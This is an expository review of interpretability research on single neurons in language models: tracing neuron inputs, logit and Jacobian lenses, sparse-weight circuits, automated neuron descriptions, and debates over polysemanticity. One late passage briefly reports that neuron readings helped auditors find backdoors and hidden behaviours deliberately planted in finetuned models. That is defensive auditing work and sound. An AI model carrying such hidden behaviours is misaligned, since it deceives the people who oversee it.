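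Comparing a neuron's activations on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect can rule out more explanations of what it responds to. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studied a neuron in GPT-2 small that is strongly active when the model's next-token prediction seems uncertain, for example on fragments of words. To test whether it also responds to ambiguous grammar, he wrote 15 pairs of sentences such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". In the second sentence, a reader may take "the vet" as the object of "scratched" and have to reinterpret the sentence at "took". The neuron's average activation was 0.102 in one version and 0.105 in the other. Fifteen pairs can detect only a fairly large difference, but the result makes a strong response to this kind of ambiguity unlikely.

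### Tracing what drives the neuron

Because the residual stream is a sum, a plain neuron's pre-activation is a sum as well:

z = [c₁(w_in · u₁) + c₂(w_in · u₂) + …] / s + b

Here each u is the output vector of an earlier component and c is that component's activation. The embedding counts as a component with c = 1. As before, s is the number the normalisation divides by, and w_in includes any learned scale. For a given text, the formula shows exactly how much each earlier component pushed the neuron up or down. The large number of terms is a problem. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the terms cover 33,792 earlier neurons and 9,216 "attention dimensions", the individual numbers that the attention heads gather before writing to the stream.

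Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many of these terms a neuron needs. They scored each one by how much its contribution varies across texts:

relevance = (w_in · u)² × variance of c/s

A component scores low if its output vector is nearly perpendicular to the neuron's input weights, or if its activation hardly changes. The researchers kept the embeddings and the highest-scoring components for each neuron, replaced every other component's activation with its mean, and recomputed the pre-activation. They did this for every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a gated model. The replacements affected only the target neuron's sum, and s kept its original value, so the test measures direct inputs to a neuron and does not involve logits.

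With 5% of the components kept, the trimmed sum ranked a token where the neuron was active (an activation above 0.5) above one where it was not more than 90% of the time in most layers. Keeping a random 25% gave the correct ranking only about 70–86% of the time in the middle layers. In the first layer, keeping 1% was nearly enough, because the token's own embedding largely determines the neuron's activation there. In other layers, the important inputs tended to come from the layers just before the neuron.

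For that last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, 5% is about 2,150 components, far more than anyone will read through. Most of them are inactive on any one text, though. When Knittel and Pfister also silenced all but the most active 5% of earlier neurons, the results barely changed. If 5% of the neurons are active, perhaps a hundred or so of the kept components are active at once. The counts are upper bounds, since a better score might need fewer components. The score treats each component separately, so two components that always cancel each other would both rank high even though together they do nothing. The attention dimensions are also less natural units than neurons, because one can rotate them within a head without changing what the head computes.

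A second experiment partly answers the objection that errors did not propagate. The researchers trimmed every neuron's inputs in all layers at once, so that errors could build up, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Moderate trimming barely changed it. With harsher trimming, choosing inputs separately for each neuron lost its advantage over keeping the most variable components for all neurons. This happened between 10% and 5% for the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen, the only gated model, which therefore needed the most inputs. The researchers describe both experiments as evidence that a small set of inputs is sufficient, but neither shows that those inputs are necessary.

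### Turning an output vector into words

A researcher can multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding and sort the scores to see which tokens the neuron could promote directly. The logit lens, a popular method, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

Many neurons produce a list with no obvious theme. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, tries to split such a neuron into several vectors that each have one. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution is dominated by a few extreme values:

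kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the kurtosis would be about 2,000. To check that kurtosis tracks meaning, the researchers used neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts. The typical neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B.

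Given a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length that makes this quantity as small as possible:

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

The first part rewards a sharply focused list of tokens, the second keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between them. Each vector found this way is called a "vocabulary channel". After finding one, the method masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. It uses no text and never runs the model.

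The researchers then tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For the gate weights, between 46% and 71% of channels passed the test with 40 matching and 40 other examples, depending on the layer. Features from sparse autoencoders passed 33–49% of the time, and random descriptions 17–25%. Subtracting a channel from the gate weights pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on the texts that matched the channel best and left it nearly unchanged on other texts. The effect on matching texts follows partly from the method, because the researchers had assigned texts to the channel by how strongly they aligned with it. The near absence of an effect on other texts is more informative, since it shows that different texts drive the neuron through different parts of its weights.

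Output channels are harder to interpret as separate parts. A neuron has only one output vector, so it writes all of its output channels at once, in fixed proportions, whenever it is active. To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the output vector into a prompt that led the model to repeat whatever it was given, and counted the words the model produced. Removing a channel cut the count of that channel's words by 87–90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14–24% on average. This shows that the model can decode those words from the vector in a specially built prompt, but the neuron might be contributing to something else on ordinary text.

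### Why early layers need a different lens

Multiplying by the unembedding assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Near the end of the network that is a reasonable approximation, but an early neuron writes a vector that dozens of later layers may transform before it reaches the logits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, try to correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it gives, for a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream at one layer, the resulting change in each coordinate of the final stream. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

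J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t)

The average covers all positions t and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on later tokens. To read a neuron's output vector this way, one computes J × w_out and then multiplies the result by the unembedding. If later layers changed nothing, J would be the identity matrix and the lens would be the same as the logit lens.

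The logit lens reads a neuron's direct effect, while the Jacobian lens estimates the average total effect of a small change in its activation. For the attention head whose output six later heads mostly cancel, the logit lens includes everything the head writes. The Jacobian lens would include only the roughly 9% that survives, provided the cancellation is similar across prompts. Averaging can also hide effects that vary by context. If a vector raises the logit for "are" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero. The Jacobian lens also has vectors only for words that are single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black".

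Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out an unstated intermediate step. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments in the layers before them. The Jacobian lens found more of the intermediate steps on all six sets, narrowly on two and by a large margin on four. Removing the directions it picked out also changed the model's output about twice as much on the multi-step questions. But its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network, so an early neuron's output vector may remain unreadable by either method.

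These comparisons concern large models, while many neuron studies use GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. That is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found it the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token, and attribute this to its showing intermediate steps instead. But in the post it also did worse on the few tokens after the next one, where it should have had an advantage. The post fitted the lens on 30 to 150 text sequences, which may be enough, since the original researchers beat the logit lens on their own tests with as few as 10. For now there is little reason to prefer the Jacobian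 lens on GPT-2.

Both lenses show what is in the stream but not how it got there. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing methods that find variables from methods that find algorithms. For example, finding "Mars" in the stream doesn't identify which neurons wrote it.

### Finding the neuron's readers

A neuron's output vector can affect later neurons and attention heads as well as the predicted tokens directly, and for most neurons outside the last layer the direct effect is probably not the main one. To find later neurons that read the vector, researchers compute its dot products with their input vectors, called virtual weights. For an attention head, they multiply the vector by the head's matrices to see whether it affects where the head attends or what the head copies. *Universal Neurons* found neurons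 that in effect switch a head off by making it attend to the first token of the text.

A large dot product can arise by chance. Two random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, but the best match between a neuron and 43,000 random vectors will have a cosine of about 0.15. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that superposition forces a neuron's weights to overlap with directions unrelated to its function, a problem that more data can't remove. They also measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to particular directions from the layer before. In the middle of the network, directions from the Jacobian lens produced up to about ten times the response of random ones. The output vectors of single neurons produced about the same response as random directions throughout the network. This suggests that the next layer does not respond especially strongly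 to a typical neuron's output. But the measurement fed each direction to the layer alone, without the rest of the residual stream, and averaged over the whole layer, so a few of its neurons could still respond strongly.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Most of these difficulties come from the number of connections, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with very few. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do simple tasks with everything else fixed at its mean activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

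One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark, one to double quotes and one to single quotes. They write to two coordinates of the residual stream. The first is positive for either mark, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, a head in a later layer uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second, whose sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit has nine connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the network in total, few enough for a person to check each one.

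In another circuit, reading the weights predicted behaviour that nobody had observed. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one head averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. If that is the algorithm, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both errors occurred, the first in the complete model as well as in the extracted circuit. This comes close to meeting the demanding standard for a mechanism, because the account predicted failures on inputs that were not used to find it.

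Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a single weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. If the rule is right, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo the damage, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply should not. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 9.6% in the sparse story model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

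The weights of the speech-verb neuron in the sparse story model show detail that its activations could not. It has 86 nonzero input weights. Of the 20 with the largest effects, six raise its activation on verbs of speech and three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed". One responds to "would" and "could", seven to punctuation, and three to more specific tokens. Some of these labels are uncertain. For example, the rule for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of that weight's effect.

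No reliable rule was found for most nonzero weights, even in the sparse models, but some of these failures came from limits on the kind of rule allowed. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98, on a scale with a maximum of about 1, when rules could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. The larger obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They have begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones, and changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model made the linked dense model more likely to output the other mark. This encouraging result shows that the two models share a signal, but the dense model could still compute it differently.

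### A readable programme in GPT-2's last layer

Balogh attempted something similar in an ordinary dense model, naming 27 of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP layer. He recorded activations over 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and looked at which neurons were active together and which tokens their output vectors promote. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most ordinary text. When few of them are active, the layer's output tends to raise the probability of the correct next token, by 0.187 on average when none are active, but when five or more are active, it slightly lowers that probability. Another 20 neurons form what he calls an exception handler, led by the neuron from the "struggled" and "scratched" test, which is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens.

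Balogh writes this up as a short computer program that begins, in effect, "if the exception neuron fires, then". The network can't be running that program literally, because neurons in one MLP layer all compute at the same time from the same input, so the exception neuron can't switch the others on. Balogh accepts this and calls the program diagnostic rather than causal. He compares the exception neuron to a vote counter, whose removal would not change the election. Setting the neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

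Someone who read only weights and activations would have ranked two groups of neurons in this layer in the wrong order of importance, because the group with the larger output matters less to the model's predictions. Five "core" neurons, including the exception neuron, account for 54% of the size of the layer's output on exception tokens, and their output vectors all promote common words such as "the" and "and". Zeroing all five raises perplexity by 0.2%. Ten others, which suppress wrong candidates, account for only 23% of the output, but zeroing them raises perplexity by 1.3%. The study covers a single layer of one small model on one kind of text, and Balogh found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers.

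### What reading leaves open

Weights alone can't show whether a neuron is ever active, but dissection can also include recording activations. Neuron D in the four-neuron network is never active, and recording its activation on real text would show this at once. The same recordings give the actual size of each push on a later neuron, which one can compare with that neuron's distance from its threshold. Knittel and Pfister's experiments combine weights and activations systematically, confirming on real text that the connections they selected are enough to reproduce a neuron's activity.

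Reading weights can reveal things that interventions on single neurons miss, such as the backup neuron B. B's weights show that it subtracts A's output from x and has the same effect on the margin as A. This is obvious in a network with four neurons, but in a real model thousands of neurons will have a negative connection from any given neuron and a somewhat similar output vector, and their weights alone won't show which of them would take over.

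Recordings also can't establish how much the behaviour depends on a neuron, as Balogh's core neurons show, and they are of little help in tracing indirect routes. Between a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small and one in the last are ten MLP layers, whose 30,720 neurons could each relay a signal. About 425 million more routes pass through two intermediate neurons, not counting longer routes or any that pass through attention. Each route may be too weak to notice, but their combined effect may still be larger than that of the direct connection. The Jacobian lens adds up all of these routes, but only for small changes and only on average. To find the combined effect of a large change for a particular text, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and run the rest of the network.

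## Whether one neuron has one describable job

Dissecting a neuron usually produces a short description, such as "responds to verbs of speech". The description explains something only if it covers most of what the neuron does. For years it seemed that no short description could do that for most neurons, but in late 2026 several researchers reported that short descriptions fit most neurons in current language models. These researchers studied different models from the earlier sceptics, but they also tested descriptions differently and counted different activations.

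### The first descriptions and their scores

Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that such explanations change with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this finding among the reasons why the field moved away from neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 6 on film titles and 5 on the names of ships. In a collection of film reviews, its top twenty texts will all be about films, and in a collection of naval histories they will all be about ships. Each list has one obvious theme and would lead to a confident description that misses the other half of what the neuron responds to, and collecting more text of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

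Two years later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the work in an OpenAI project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used each description to guess the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Each description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

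Even the best of these descriptions were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of them on average. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and found that only 50% of those fit the description. One neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

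A description can get a high score from GPT-4 and still be this inaccurate because five random excerpts rarely contain the cases on which it fails. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that the scoring will come across the mistake is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

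If p is one in a thousand, that is about 0.5%, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score even though its precision is only 50%.

Their test is also strict because they counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, so a barely active neuron counted as much as a strongly active one. A description that fits every strong activation and no weak ones could have a recall of 50% or less. This matters when comparing their results with the 2026 work, most of which concerns strong activations.

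### Testing a description by intervention

A neuron can respond to a concept even if the model doesn't use that neuron to handle the concept. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model uses a neuron by copying its activations between prompts, in tasks whose answer depends on the concept. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, copying that neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" into the first prompt should change the answer to 2001.

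Huang and colleagues ran such tests for a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 80,000 of the neurons that GPT-4 had described. Tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They changed between 1% and 100% of the neurons at a time, choosing them by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept on the test inputs. On most tasks, changing the neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as changing random ones, though for numbers it did so somewhat more often. Changing the neurons that tracked the concept altered the answer far more often on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons, which is still hundreds, accounted for 80% of the effect. They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected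 way.

The two tests can disagree simply because the network has a backup for the neuron. Neuron A in the four-neuron network is active exactly when x is 1, so the description "x is 1" has perfect precision and recall. But the description fails the intervention test, because when A's activation from the x = 0 run is copied into the x = 1 run, B takes over and the margin stays at 5.

A neuron can also fail the intervention test when its description is accurate. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on every year and 0 on everything else, so "years" describes it perfectly. Copying its activation from a prompt with 2000 to a prompt with 2023 changes nothing, because it outputs 3 on both, and the neuron fails. To pass, it would have to output different values for different years. A group of neurons can pass more easily, since each may respond to some years more than others, and the pattern across the group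 then identifies the year. The result is a good reason not to use GPT-4's descriptions to choose which neurons to edit, as Huang and colleagues say, but a weaker reason to think that single neurons have no describable role.

A neuron can also fit its description poorly and still affect the answer. One that is active on both years and prices would have poor recall under the description "years", but prompts about years contain no prices, and copying the neuron's activation might well change the answer. Two neurons with the same accurate description can also have different functions. Huang and colleagues suggest that an early neuron described as "numerical values" might detect a number, while a later one with the same description compares two of them.

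### Cammarata's case that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to create the view that neurons are tangled and now thinks it was mistaken. He calls his essay, published in October 2026, a working hypothesis. He counts each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate pole, so a gated neuron has two. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, many of them with minor offshoots close to it. Roughly 7% do two related things, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

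Counting poles rather than neurons makes the figure more favourable. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons. Even a neuron with two clean poles could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Counting the poles separately is reasonable, because the two signs add opposite vectors to the stream and a researcher can easily tell them apart. But the 90% doesn't measure how many neurons have only one job.

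The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated. But a person can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate associations, so the links in such an explanation could be invented. Watching the neuron during training partly guards against this, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

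Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the best known examples of polysemantic neurons. When he and others first studied it, its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. When he varied the network's size over a 300-fold range, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, and larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would instead expect small networks to represent unrelated things with the same neuron. He also disputes the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to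 Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

If the old networks were messy because of their architecture, then results on them are weak evidence about new ones, and that includes results that count against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image network, the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. The comparison is fair for AlexNet, but AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

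A theoretical argument supports Cammarata's side. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, for instance, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile, and that one method of splitting a network's weights into parts yielded fewer active MLP parts than there are neurons. Even if this is right, it rules out only one explanation for neurons with several jobs. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others, including features that the network represents nonlinearly.

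The 1.7% figure comes from an automated score on GPT-2 XL, while the 90% figure comes from Cammarata's preliminary audits of a much newer model, in which he counts related offshoots as part of one job. The difference between them is therefore not a measurement of progress. Cammarata attributes the rise to better tools and modern models, and he warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure. Some of the rise must also come from the looser standard, though it is hard to say how much.

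### Grouping activations by their circuits

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), tests more of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

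Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. Loss, which measures prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If it started at 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, which raises perplexity by about 6%. A neuron set to zero for one token could be among the strongest for the next, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

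They then asked how many different things each neuron does, this time comparing subcircuits rather than texts. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the output, which gave a small subcircuit around the neuron. They clustered the subcircuits from many of the neuron's activations and called each cluster a mode. Two texts with no common theme can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron receives similar input and similar later neurons use its output. The approach can also separate texts that look alike. It fits the definition of a mechanism better than a list of texts does, because it covers what the neuron is for as well as when it is active.

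Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that these too have few modes. Weighting modes by their causal effect is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour. It is less suited to checking whether a neuron ever does something unexpected, because a mode that appears once in a million tokens would carry almost no weight.

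### Three tests of the new descriptions

Language-model agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text. This is impressive, but the test, like GPT-4's scoring in 2023, rarely catches descriptions that are too broad. It does catch descriptions that are too narrow, because the judge misses passages where the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado and its description is "western US states". If 1% of random passages mention another western state, the judge will wrongly expect activity in that 1%. With equal numbers of active and random passages, its accuracy falls by only half a percentage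 point. The test would be much harder if the inactive passages were about Utah and Nevada.

The simulation test connects a description to the model's output. Ablating a neuron does some damage to the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the missing activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

recovery = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that could be undone

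In the range of strong activations, the simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable increase in loss. For example, if ablation raised the loss on some set of texts by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the simulation would recover about 0.006.

This is a better measure than the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, because it weights errors by how much they affect the rest of the network. It also avoids a difficulty in Huang and colleagues' intervention test, since a neuron that outputs 3 on every year can do perfectly well on this measure. But the simulated activations still multiply the neuron's real output vector, so a description could be wrong about what the neuron writes, or which later components use it, and still recover all of the damage. The test checks an account of when and how strongly the neuron is active, and uses the output only to weight the errors.

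Finally, the researchers used descriptions to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Drawn curves similarly excited curve neurons in InceptionV1. It's hard to see how a description could produce such text without capturing something that drives the neuron, but the test can't rule out that other things drive it too. Someone could write a passage about films that activates the film-and-ship neuron very strongly without discovering that it also responds to ships.

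### Different inputs, one output

Shone and Dunlap approach the question from the neuron's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream on both a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by those inputs alone, it would look like a textbook polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't include the name. Its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

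Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which partly answers the worry that a direction may change meaning between early and late layers.

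The 1% figure can't be compared with Cammarata's 2–4% or with Huang and colleagues' error rates because it measures something different. A neuron has only one output vector, so apart from the sign it can't write one thing about password crackers and another about Gospels. Shone and Dunlap therefore had to find out whether the vector itself mixes unrelated concepts. Their answer seems to conflict with that of Avrahamy and colleagues, who split output vectors into several vocabulary channels, all written together. Both can be right if most of a neuron's channels are related, or if only one of them usually matters in a given context. Neither group's results show which explanation is correct.

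An account of a neuron's mechanism has to cover both what activates the neuron and what it does to the logits. The description "writes John" lets a researcher predict how the neuron will affect the logits when it is active, but not when it will be active. For that, the researcher needs to know that certain software and certain books both activate it. It seems reasonable to call this one job with several triggers, as long as nobody concludes that the texts that activate the neuron most must share a theme.

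Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore have a describable role without being decisive on its own, which makes it less surprising that Huang and colleagues could not change an answer by altering one neuron.

A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether the readings are good enough to be useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them without further training to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model by adding neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. These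 results independently support the readings of the chosen neurons, but they are weaker evidence about neurons in general because the researchers picked neurons that looked suitable for each purpose.

### More models and more neurons

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without experts) and six mixtures of experts. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In the dense Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This trend is encouraging, but even 21.5% is far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

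The number of neurons went up, because larger models have so many more of them. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, 36 times as many as the smallest, and all four dense families had the same pattern:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
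| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain everything a model does on a token by reading its active neurons one at a time, since they would have to read 286,000 descriptions for a single token. But it is not evidence that each neuron has several jobs. If a larger model replaces one neuron for cars with fifty for particular kinds of car, as Cammarata's image networks did, it could need more neurons per token while each becomes easier to describe. The count also covers everything that goes into the prediction. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of raw neurons, which suggests that a particular behaviour may need far fewer.

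Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not count its neurons. In the study, including those neurons raises the share of active neurons their procedure keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai found that ranking all the neurons together required keeping only 12% for the same loss. By this measure the model is still sparse, and sparser than the dense models, but the difference is smaller than it appeared from the 7.8% figure.

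The other result concerns the router, which decides which tokens each expert receives. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But if the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there may look like a specialist in law simply because it processes little else. To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons then looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting of tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and the effect there could be smaller. Cammarata's main audits are of Qwen3-32B, which has no router, so this objection doesn't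 apply to them. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test his 90% figure.

### Which texts the descriptions have to fit

testingthewaters (2026) raises a new form of the 2021 dataset problem in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, arguing that the Goodfire results depend on which prompts and documents the researchers used. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a description should be tested on unusual text. testingthewaters suggests using patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, strings of nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to make the model break its rules. The post also proposes that an explanation should help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

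A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains far more text than someone could see by reading lists of top texts by hand, and it should include text about both films and ships. But its size doesn't guarantee variety. If a neuron has a second job that only an artificial task brings out, ordinary documents may never activate it, just as the data for the four-neuron network never activated D. The text that Tigges and colleagues wrote to excite neurons goes beyond the corpus, but it follows the existing descriptions. A better check would be to freeze the descriptions and then test them on the kinds of text that the post lists.

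Some relevant evidence comes from unusual models, though not from unusual prompts. In their second piece, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in finetuned models with those in the original versions. Researchers had deliberately given some of the finetuned models backdoors or other hidden behaviours, and the neurons helped an auditor find them. This is encouraging, but an auditor who can compare a model with its original version has a large advantage in knowing where to look.

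### What holds only for strong activations

Tigges and colleagues say their case is strongest at the extremes. They report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe. The upper range alone covers 30,000 of every million tokens, more than the old lists of top texts did, but the two ranges together still leave out 94% of the distribution. The 73% recovery in the simulation test applies to strong activations only. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures depends on the threshold, and he puts the share nearer 97% in small samples where he considered strong activations. He says weaker activations include related things. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Huang and colleagues counted every activation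 above zero, so their low recall and the newer results could both be correct, even for the same neuron.

Shone and Dunlap's claim is less restricted by activation strength. The neuron's output vector is the same at any strength, so if it carries one concept when the neuron is strongly active, it carries the same one when the neuron is weakly active. At low strength, it remains uncertain why the neuron is active at all and whether anything uses the small amount it writes.

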